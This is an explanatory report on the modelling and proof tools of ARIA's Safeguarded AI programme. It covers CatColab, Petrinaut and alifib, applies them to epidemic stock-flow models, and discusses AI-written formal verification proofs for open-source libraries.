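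Some infinite-dimensional spaces are σ-compact. For example, an infinite row of tanks, each with a level between 0 and 4.5 metres, has a state space that is compact in the product topology, and therefore σ-compact. If the levels have no upper limit, the space is not σ-compact.

For the software, Ammann wants a database that checks proofs as data are written to it. It would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, and could reject a change without a valid proof. Suppose one AI agent lowers the drain coefficient of the lower tank to 0.2, while another, working on its own copy, adds a component whose safety depends on h2 ≤ 4. Ordinary version control would merge the two edits because they touch different lines. The planned database should reject the merge and report the bound that no longer holds. It should also recheck only what a change affects,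 and let many agents work on separate copies without waiting for each other.

ARIA (2025) invited bids in February 2025 to implement the language and design its user interface. The two parts were worth £14.2 million in total, for three to six teams, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Longterm Wiki names one of the projects as GAIOS, led by Peter van Hardenberg of the research lab Ink & Switch and Martin Kleppmann of Cambridge, but marks its record of the grant as unverifiable. The attribution is plausible because Ammann's reading list includes Automerge, a library from Kleppmann and Ink & Switch that merges edits made on separate machines.

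### Delivery so far

| Aim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A community of theory projects | delivered | 22 projects, against the 10 to 16 expected |
| A common base for many modelling languages | partly delivered | DOTS covers many kinds of system on paper |
| Probability and Knightian uncertainty together | partly delivered | Liell-Cock and Staton's library, for finitely many outcomes |
| Certificates that combine | partly delivered | Capucci and Myers's rules, so far without software |
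| Any σ-compact state space | not yet shown | an aim since 2024 |
| Neural controllers in the same language | not yet shown | still an aim in Ammann's thesis |
| A database that checks proofs on writing | not yet shown | a design goal in May 2026 |
| The single reference definition | not yet shown | still an aim in May 2026 |

Under the original timetable, the reference definition was due in the second phase, by September 2026. In May 2026, Ammann still described it as something the programme aimed to deliver, now along with a library of results about what composes. ARIA's website still called it "the intended output" in late September, but this is weak evidence of a delay, because the same sentence had been there since at least November 2025 and ARIA may not have updated it. If the definition is late, the software teams would be affected first, because their job is to implement it. They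 would have to work from the separate papers, which have no common notation or definition of a system.

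## What can the new modelling software build and check?

The programme's software teams are building tools without waiting for a reference definition. In October 2024, Topos Institute announced CatColab, a modelling tool that runs in a web browser, and ARIA now supports it. HASH, a company that leads the programme's work on how people use the tools, makes Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for Petri nets. Both tools can build and run models, but their published features don't include producing a certificate for a safety specification.

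Modelling software can do four things that are easy to confuse. A well-formedness check rejects a model that breaks the rules of its language, such as a tank connected to a level instead of a flow. A simulation computes how the model behaves for one inflow history. Model checking examines every state the model can reach, usually by listing them all. A proof, such as the box for the two tanks, can cover infinitely many states without listing them, and a separate program can check the proof.

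### Foxes, rabbits and grass

Patterson (2024), in *CatColab*, gave the tool's aim as opening category-theoretic modelling languages to people with no training in category theory. A user starts a notebook, which is a page of cells, and picks a logic, CatColab's term for a modelling language. The example in Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) uses causal loop diagrams. It declares two variables, Prey and Predator, and two links:

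```
feeds:  Prey     → Predator    positive
eats:   Predator → Prey        negative
```

More prey means more predators, and more predators means less prey. To model foxes, rabbits and grass, the user opens a second notebook, declares three variables and adds two cells of a type called Instantiate. Each cell imports a copy of the first model and ties its variables to those of the new one:

| Copy | Prey | Predator |
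|---|---|---|
| Rabbit–Grass | Grass | Rabbit |
| Fox–Rabbit | Rabbit | Fox |

The result has three variables and four links. Because links compose, it also contains an influence of foxes on grass that neither copy has. Foxes reduce rabbits and rabbits reduce grass, so more foxes means more grass.

CatColab can then analyse the finished model. One analysis, new in Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), draws the composition pattern, an undirected wiring diagram that shows which variables the copies share, in this case Rabbit. The diagram helps users catch a mistake that no well-formedness check can find. If the user swaps Fox and Rabbit in the second copy, so that rabbits eat foxes, CatColab still accepts the model because every link still joins two variables.

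### How instantiation works

Behind the Instantiate cell is DoubleTT, a type theory that Owen Lynch implemented. A type theory is a formal language whose rules determine which expressions are well formed and which of them are equal. DoubleTT takes a double theory as a parameter, so the same machinery serves causal loop diagrams, Petri nets and the other logics. In slightly simplified notation, the two notebooks are:

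```
type PredatorPrey := [
  Prey : Variable,
  Predator : Variable,
  feeds : Positive[Prey, Predator],
  eats : Negative[Predator, Prey]
]

type FoodChain := [
  Fox : Variable,  Rabbit : Variable,  Grass : Variable,
  RG : PredatorPrey & [ .Prey := Grass,  .Predator := Rabbit ],
  FR : PredatorPrey & [ .Prey := Rabbit, .Predator := Fox ]
]
```

Each bracketed list is a record type, a list of named fields in which later fields can refer to earlier ones. The part after `&` narrows some of the fields. For example, `.Prey := Grass` gives the field `Prey` a singleton type, whose only possible value is `Grass`. The software replaces `RG.Predator` and `FR.Prey` with `Rabbit` wherever they appear. It can then check whether the link from grass to rabbits ends where the link from rabbits to foxes begins just by comparing two names.

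Mathematically, this is the same gluing operation that merged the "infected" places of two Petri nets. *0002 DoubleTT* (Patterson, 2026) contrasts it with the method in an older library, Catlab, which collects shared variables into equivalence classes. The class containing `RG.Predator` and `FR.Prey` would have no preferred member, so the software would have no good way to choose which name to display. DoubleTT avoids this choice because the user has already declared Rabbit in the top-level model. That model can also become a component of a larger one, with no extra code to manage the order of the steps.

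DoubleTT can only combine models of the same double theory, so a Petri net can't go straight into a system of differential equations. It also combines them only by sharing variables. Capucci and Myers's rules for certificates concern machines that feed outputs into inputs, so they have no direct counterpart in CatColab yet. Patterson wrote this account of the design after the software existed and warns that it is not accurate as documentation, since it omits some features and describes others that the original implementation lacked.

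### What the 2026 releases added

| Release | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| v0.4 | 8 January | Petri nets with three analyses; Instantiate cells for the simplest logics |
| v0.5 | 23 March | Petri nets that share places |
| v0.6 | 1 June | stock-flow diagrams that share stocks; polynomial differential equations; composition patterns; edit history |

With v0.6, CatColab users can combine models in every logic by sharing variables. This was apparently the latest major release as of 22 November 2026, since CatColab's documentation says each major release comes with a blog post and Topos Institute's blog had none for a later one. A development version has newer features but is more likely to have bugs.

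Two of the three Petri net analyses are simulations. One uses the law of mass action to turn the net into differential equations. The other, which was CatColab's first stochastic analysis, moves individual tokens at random times. The difference matters when numbers are small. Suppose one infected person enters a large town where nearly everyone is susceptible, and infections at first happen at twice the rate of recoveries. The differential equations always give an epidemic, but in the stochastic simulation the disease has an even chance of dying out early, because the first few patients may recover before infecting enough others.

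Each stochastic run still gives only one possible history. The third analysis, model checking, determines whether a net can reach chosen arrangements of tokens from a given start. The waterworks whose two buildings pass water back and forth would be a good test. Sharing places B, C and D joins the two nets before the check runs, so the check can find the route from A to E that chaining the separate results missed.

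The polynomial equations in v0.6 implement the approach from Patterson's work on set-theoretic models, in which a user lists contributions to each variable's rate of change. CatColab displays the resulting equations and simulates them. Polynomials are less restrictive than they look, because an extra variable can stand for another function. Topos Institute defines sine and cosine as the solutions of two polynomial equations, then imports them into a larger model. The same trick gives a tank whose outflow depends on the square root of its level. With s for the square root and r for 1/s, the equations are:

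```
dh/dt = u - k s
ds/dt =  0.5 r  (u - k s)
dr/dt = -0.5 r³ (u - k s)
```

All the right-hand sides are polynomials. But the equations fail for an empty tank, where r would be infinite, and the tanks in the original specification start empty.

### Checking tables against rules

CatColab's developers are also working on models of tabular data. *Changing the frame*, an essay in the ARIA SgAI Notebook, a site for the programme's working notes, uses US airline records with three tables. A ticket covers a whole journey, a market covers one direction of it, and a coupon covers one flight. Every coupon links to its market and its ticket, and every market links to its ticket.

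The user can add the rule that going from coupon to market to ticket must lead to the same ticket as going directly from coupon to ticket. A type checker tests every row and marks any that break the rule. If the rule holds, the direct link is redundant, so the user can delete its column and have the software compute it when needed.

A language model suggests rules, such as that every ticket has at least one market, and the checker tests them against the data. Many of the suggested rules hold, but some don't. A waterworks could use the same method to check that every sensor reading belongs to the right tank. This goes beyond checking syntax, but it covers only the rows already in the table, not readings that arrive later.

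### Libraries for programmers

AlgebraicJulia is a family of packages for the Julia programming language. Catlab provides general tools for building categorical structures and joining them together, and the other packages apply these tools to particular kinds of model. AlgebraicPetri.jl (2023) connects Catlab to a Petri net package and implements the open nets of Baez and Master. StockFlow does something similar for stock-flow diagrams, and Decapodes handles partial differential equations on curved surfaces and other manifolds.

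Decapodes covers models that use partial differential equations, which CatColab lacks. These equations are needed to describe quantities that can differ from point to point, such as the temperature of the water in a tank, whereas the tank's level is a single number.

The user writes Julia code that defines the parts and the pattern connecting them. The packages assemble the composite and convert it into a form that a numerical solver can run, so the usual output is a simulation. CatColab is meant to remove the need to program. Its version 0.6 includes a service for running Julia packages, but so far only one proof-of-concept analysis uses it, to convert a diagram into a table. Topos Institute plans to use the service for partial differential equations and for agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals.

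### Petri nets with physics

Petrinaut's nets can contain more than tokens that move. They are stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets (SDCPNs), which Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions. ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026) builds them up from ordinary nets with four additions:

- Tokens carry data, called colours, and a transition can have a guard that permits it to fire only for certain data.
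- Each transition waits for a random time before it fires, and the rate can depend on the data.
- The data can change continuously while a token stays in a place, following a differential equation.
- The differential equation can include random noise.

The main example is a supplier that refills customers' tanks of liquid nitrogen. In the version with random times, a customer takes a unit at a rate of 0.80 per hour, a unit boils off at 0.16 per hour, and a tanker on its way arrives at 1/6 per hour. The simulator draws a waiting time for each event, say 0.45, 3.1 and 2.8 hours, and carries out the event with the shortest wait. Here the customer takes a unit, the clock moves forward 0.45 hours, and the simulator draws again.

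Even this version can show the drawback of sharing one tanker between two customers. A tank with 16 units left lasts about 17 hours. If the tanker is on its way to the other customer, it may need 9 hours to get there, 4 to return and 6 to reach the first customer. That is 19 hours in total, so the first customer's tank could run out before the tanker arrives.

This model's waiting times are unrealistic because the tanker arrives within the first hour on 15 per cent of trips, even though the mean journey is six hours. The full SDCPN instead draws a journey time from a more suitable distribution, stores it on the tanker's token and counts it down. It also replaces single units of nitrogen with a continuous level and adds the pressure that builds up as liquid boils off. When the pressure reaches a set point, a relief valve opens and 0.4 units escape.

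Two further examples are larger. One models eight trucks, each represented by a token with 19 data fields, such as brake wear and driving hours. The other follows batches of silicon wafers through 28 steps on 16 shared machines. All three examples are demonstrations of what the language can express. In the gas model, for instance, the supplier's plant breaks down unrealistically often so that users can see it happen.

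In the formula that ARIA SgAI Notebook gives for continuous change, a token's rate of change depends only on its own data and fixed constants. Two connected tanks would therefore have to be modelled as one token carrying both levels, although they are separate objects in the plant. The programme's code repository lists designs for building Petri nets from smaller ones and for comparing two versions of a net as in progress, and designs for abstraction as planned. CatColab v0.6 has an experimental feature for importing Petri nets from Petrinaut.

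### Checks that cover every run

The simplest version of the gas model has no times or probabilities, so it is suitable for model checking. The tank starts with 42 units and has room for 54. The supplier orders a load of 12 units whenever the level is at 15 or below, with at most two loads on order. After an order, deliveries can therefore bring the level to at most 15 + 24 = 39 units, so the tank never fills completely, whatever the sequence of events.

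A faulty variant of the model places an order only after the customer has drawn 8 units, and ignores evaporation. If 35 of the 42 units evaporate while the customer draws the other 7, the tank is empty but the count of drawn units stays at 7. The variant therefore never places an order, and the production line never restarts.

Simulation would be very unlikely to reveal this. At the rates above, five events in six are draws, and the probability that the tank runs dry before the first order is less than 1 in 10²⁰. A model checker finds the fault because it lists everything that can happen, however unlikely. The fault is also a real one, because boil-off will certainly empty the tank if the customer closes for a long holiday and draws nothing.

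When a model checker reports that a state is unreachable, the list of reachable states can serve as a certificate. Anyone can check that the list includes the starting state, that no transition leads from a state on the list to one off it, and that the bad state isn't on it. Sometimes a much shorter certificate exists. In the gas model, the liquid and the empty space in the tank always add up to 54 units, which can be verified just by checking that each transition leaves the sum unchanged. This is the discrete counterpart of checking the four edges of the box. The announcement of CatColab's reachability check doesn't mention a certificate as an output.

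These methods stop working when the level becomes a real number, because there is no finite list of states. ARIA SgAI Notebook describes formal guarantees for models with continuous states and random dynamics as an open research problem, and gives this as one reason for ARIA to invest in SDCPNs. The features that make Petrinaut's models realistic therefore also rule out the checks that work on plain nets. HASH describes Petrinaut as an editor and simulator, and says it wants its wider platform to provide probabilistic proofs of safety.

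### Putting numbers on risk

The usual way to estimate an event's probability in a model that involves chance is to run many simulations and count how often the event occurs. A HASH code change added these Monte Carlo runs to Petrinaut, and HASH described the storage for their results as "still a first implementation". Counting is impractical for very rare events, since estimating a probability of one in a billion takes billions of runs.

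SDCPNs allow faster methods, including one that splits a rare event into stages and restarts runs from the states in which earlier runs completed a stage. This works because an SDCPN's future depends only on its current state. If a collision requires nine stages, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before, a few thousand runs per stage give a good estimate. The result is still an estimate, so the earlier objection to using samples as certificates also applies.

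ULTIMATE, from Radu Calinescu's group at the University of York, comes closer to checking a probabilistic specification. Its input is a set of stochastic models, possibly of different kinds, and the dependencies between them. It then applies probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability that a property holds from the model's equations instead of from samples.

In a dependency, one model uses a result from another. Suppose a pump fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour and repairs finish at a rate of 0.19 per hour. A continuous-time model gives the fraction of time the pump is out of order as 0.01/(0.01 + 0.19), or 5 per cent. A second model, which moves in steps and includes an operator's choices, then uses 0.05 as the probability that the pump is down when a storm arrives. If the operator's best backup plan fails one time in ten, the plant overflows in 0.5 per cent of storms.

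Passing a single number between models discards any connection between the pump and the storm. The modeller has to add any shared cause, as with the two pumps on one power supply. Here, the modeller can do that by passing on the probability that the pump fails during a storm.

### Proofs

One tool from the programme, alifib, does produce proofs, though not about tanks. It is an experimental language and proof assistant by Hadzihasanovic and Kavvos in which both programs and their runs are diagrams. In the simplest example, a program consists of the letters a and b and the rule that "a b" may become "b a". Applying the rule three times turns "a b a b" into "b b a a". alifib stores those three steps as one two-dimensional diagram, with the first word along one edge and the last along the opposite edge.

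A small trusted program has checked every step in the diagram, so the diagram is a certificate that the second word is reachable from the first. AI agents can also use alifib to search for proofs, with the same program checking each step. Dalrymple wanted this division of labour, and alifib applies it to rewriting symbols. The published examples cover arithmetic and category theory, but not probabilities or differential equations.

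A text notation for working inside CatColab models is still at an early stage. Patterson's *0004 Internal languages for models* (2026) proposes a general method for designing such notations, and Topos Institute's *A uniform type theory for internal languages of categorical structures* (2026) includes Markov categories among the structures its type theory should cover. That would let CatColab users write the pump and its alarm as a short program.

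Randomness makes the design harder. Compare these two programs, where x is the state of the pump:

```
s := alarm(x);  (s, s)          one alarm, two displays

(alarm(x), alarm(x))            two alarms
```

Replacing s with its definition changes nothing in ordinary mathematics, but here it turns one alarm into two, so the notation needs rules for when to allow it. Patterson warns that standard techniques become less reliable as a language moves away from ordinary functions. In the April 2026 proposal, the examples and the proof of the central property were still to be written.

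The second piece of groundwork is to construct certificates for specific Moore machines and show that each certificate holds exactly when the intended property does. Topos Institute (2026) lists this as a next step in slides from August 2026. The results would be worked examples on paper. CatColab would then need a format for storing the certificates and a checker to verify them.

### The tools compared

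| | CatColab | AlgebraicJulia | Petrinaut | ULTIMATE | alifib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | sharing variables, in every logic | gluing, controlled by Julia code | designs in progress | one model's results set another's parameters | pasting diagrams together |
| Probability | random simulation of Petri nets | depends on the package | random times and noise | central to every model | none in the examples |
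| Continuous dynamics | polynomial equations, mass action | ordinary and partial differential equations | differential equations, with or without noise | continuous time, discrete states | none in the examples |
| Specifications | target states of a Petri net | left to the programmer | quantities measured over many runs | properties with probabilities | start and end of a rewrite |
| Strongest check | model checking of Petri nets | simulation | simulation | probabilistic model checking | proof |
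| Proof output | none announced | none built in | none announced | computed probabilities | a diagram of every step |
| Maturity | version 0.6, in active development | working libraries | public demo and published package | research tool | experimental |

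## What does practical use show?

Epidemic modelling is the best-documented application of the category-theoretic tools. Nathaniel Osgood and Xiaoyan Li were modelling COVID-19 for the Canadian government when they wrote *Compositional Modeling with Stock-Flow Diagrams* (2022) with Baez, Libkind and Patterson. The group also wrote StockFlow, the AlgebraicJulia package for these diagrams.

### Stocks, flows and an outbreak

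A small example from Baez, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Category Theory in Epidemiology*, has four stocks, which count susceptible, infected, recovered and dead people. Three flows move people between them, each at a rate given by a function:

```
infection:   S → I    rate i(S, I)
recovery:    I → R    rate r(I)
death:       I → D    rate d(I)
```

Each stock then changes at the rate of its inflows minus its outflows:

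```
dS/dt = -i(S, I)
dI/dt =  i(S, I) - r(I) - d(I)
dR/dt =  r(I)
dD/dt =  d(I)
```

Modellers often treat such a diagram as an informal sketch on the way to the equations. Topos Institute's *Categories for Epidemiology* (2023) explains that the group gave the diagrams an exact syntax, so software can store the diagram itself and process it in several ways. *A Categorical Framework for Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (Baez, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes three things StockFlow could already produce from a diagram: the differential equations, a causal loop diagram, and a system structure diagram, which shows how the stocks and flows are linked but leaves out the formulas.

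The group's largest public health example, a simplified version of a COVID-19 model used in Canada, shows that StockFlow can express a kind of model that governments use. But it isn't evidence that StockFlow is better than ordinary software, because nobody had a second team build the same model in the usual way and compared the hours or the mistakes.

In *Applied Category Theory for Modeling*, Baez reports that Osgood's team uses StockFlow extensively. This is some evidence that the package is useful, since Osgood helped lead Canada's COVID modelling and could have used other tools. But the same team develops the package, so its members are not typical users. The overview gives no figures for time saved or errors caught, and its other examples have similar gaps. For instance, it describes how oceanographers could model several species of plankton separately and then connect the models through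 the oxygen in the water, but it reports no results.

### Splitting a population

The most persuasive argument for the method comes from a routine task, dividing a model's population into groups. If an epidemiologist divides the SIR model into children and adults, its three stocks become six. One infection flow becomes four, because a susceptible person of either age can catch the disease from a child or an adult. The model also needs two recovery flows, and three flows for children who grow up while susceptible, infected or recovered. With ten groups, it would have 30 stocks and 100 infection flows, and a modeller writing them by hand could easily leave one out.

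Stratification generates them automatically. The modeller writes one model of the disease and another of the age groups, and labels every flow in both as infection, recovery or ageing. The software pairs each stock in one model with each stock in the other, and pairs the flows whose labels match:

| Type of flow | Disease model | Age model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 1 | 4 (who infects whom) | 4 |
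| Recovery | 1 | 2 (one per group) | 2 |
| Ageing | 3 (one per stock) | 1 | 3 |

This operation is a pullback. Like Codd's join, it keeps the pairs that match, in this case by type of flow. Baez argues that stratification avoids "labor-intensive and error-prone rewriting of large amounts of code". The table makes the saving in labour plausible, but the modeller still has to supply the infection rates, and 100 rates are much harder to estimate than one.

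### What ordinary tools already do

Baez and colleagues ask in their slides why modelers shouldn't just write down the differential equations. One answer is that the infection rate appears twice in the equations above but only once in the diagram, so a careless edit to the rate in the diagram can't create or destroy people.

Practical use supports diagrams more than it supports category theory. Commercial programs such as Vensim and Stella have long turned stock-flow diagrams into equations, and both have arrays that copy a stock for every age group. Category theory adds operations on whole models that different people wrote separately. It also adds a theorem that a combined diagram gives the same equations as combining the equations of its parts. A single author working on one model may never need these operations or the theorem.

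*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares guaranteed safe AI to structural engineering, where engineers already use numerical models to calculate the forces on a bridge and estimate its tolerances. Guaranteed safe AI adds a formal safety specification and the hope of very strong proofs. On this view, modelling physical things is well established, and the guarantee is the hard, unproven part. None of the epidemic examples tests the guarantee, because their outputs are simulations and diagrams.

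Another objection is that few people can read the mathematics. Topos Institute describes an open stock-flow diagram as a "horizontal 1-cell" in a double category, which won't help most epidemiologists. The developers have responded by hiding the theory from users. *Software for Compositional Modeling in Epidemiology* (Baez, 2023) presents ModelCollab, which let people draw StockFlow models in a web browser, and CatColab has since taken the same approach further. This answers the objection for users, just as people can query a database without knowing Codd's algebra. It works less well for an auditor, who has to know that the software combines models correctly and must either follow the mathematics or trust someone who does.

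The objection about libraries is harder to answer, because the category-theoretic tools have nothing comparable to Modelica's free standard library, which had about 1,400 component models by 2020. Engineers have used Modelica since the late 1990s, and a team that needs a pump, a gearbox or a heat exchanger can usually start from a component that other people have used and corrected.

Modelica also shows that composition can catch errors without category theory. If the `Tank` component is missing the equation `a.h = h`, the balance check rejects `Tank` before anyone connects it to anything. Without that check, the engineer would learn only that the whole plant was two equations short. The benefit is clear even without a controlled trial, and it grows with the size of the plant.

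Baez sees applied category theory as a complement to other modelling techniques, which is probably the right way to judge it. Modelica is far ahead for connecting pumps and pipes. The newer theory has more to offer where Modelica has little, such as relating a detailed model to a simplified one, or running the same disease model with and without randomness. Someone could test whether this saves work by giving two teams the same outbreak model and the same request, such as splitting it by age and adding a vaccine, and counting their hours and mistakes. Baez told a 2023 conference that applied category theorists should develop beautiful mathematics, use it to solve practical problems, and help the world, and that helping the world was the hardest of the three.

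### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal proof has become much cheaper. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the seL4 operating-system kernel as the older baseline. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would change these economics.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported on a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The work covered 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes. Fuzzing can find bugs but can't rule them out, because a fuzzer tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The number of possible 64-megabyte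 inputs alone has more than 150 million digits.

The researchers turned the existing fuzz tests into specifications. For each of 239 entry points, the specification required the program to exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checked them. The work took a few weeks.

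The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a binary with 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. No one will ever read most of these proofs, and no one needs to, because a proof checker verifies them. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

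Comparing this with seL4 somewhat overstates the progress. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel meets its specification, which is much stronger than showing that it doesn't crash, since a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, so the method isn't limited to shallow properties.

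### Where the model came from

Each of the 239 proofs relies on a world model that describes how a RISC-V processor executes instructions, how Linux responds to a program's requests, and how much memory is available. The model assumes a single thread. As with the tanks, the guarantee holds only to the extent that the model is accurate. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing previously unreleased trusted components, as well as specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and inviting others to verify the work.

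The RISC-V processor model is easier to get right than a model of a water tank, because the designers of RISC-V decided what each instruction does and manufacturers build chips to match. Two tank outlets of the same make can drain at different rates, but an instruction means the same thing in every program, so all 239 proofs used one processor model.

Even an exact model can take a lot of work. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a program compiled for x86 processors, which are far more common than RISC-V processors but considerably harder to model. Like Anthropic, Leip's team worked on the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

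The specifications were also largely in place, because programmers had already written the fuzz tests. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec*, much as Ammann does, that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They discuss how Boris Cherny of Anthropic used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalise a software toolkit, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome the fixes but point out that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. Their company sells help with this bottleneck, but the 123 libraries support their argument, because Anthropic's team began with a fixed processor design and ready-made tests.

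### A certificate for an epidemic

Cheap proof would still help with physical and social models, as an epidemic shows. Let s be the share of people who are susceptible and x the share who are infected. Measure time in infectious periods, and let R be the number of people that one case infects when everyone else is susceptible:

```
ds/dt = -R s x
dx/dt =  R s x - x
```

Suppose a health service can cope as long as no more than 16 per cent of people are infected at once. The certificate is the quantity

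```
V = x + s - ln(s)/R
```

Differentiating V and substituting the two equations gives zero, so V never changes. If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, V is very close to 1, so x is always approximately 1 - s + ln(s)/R. This is largest when s = 1/R. For R = 2, the peak is 15.3 per cent, so the specification holds.

The certificate covers some human behaviour that nobody can predict, because it requires only an upper limit on R. If people meet less often when they hear of an outbreak, and more often when they get bored of staying at home, R varies over time. As long as R never exceeds 2, the same V, calculated with R = 2, can only stay level or fall, so the bound of 15.3 per cent still holds.

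An AI system could find certificates like this for much larger models, with dozens of age groups and regions, and a checker could verify them in moments. But neither could establish that R is at most 2. If a new variant raises R to 2.5, 23.3 per cent of the population is infected at the peak and the health service is overwhelmed. The equations also assume everybody mixes evenly, so the bound doesn't apply to a single care home, where most residents could be infected in the same week.

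For some physical systems, engineers can use a more modest specification. For example, they can formalise the design code for bridges and prove that a design complies with it, rather than prove that the bridge will stand. The owner, the builder and the regulator could then each check the proof without relying on the designer's word. Their confidence in the code itself would still come from experience with earlier bridges built to it.
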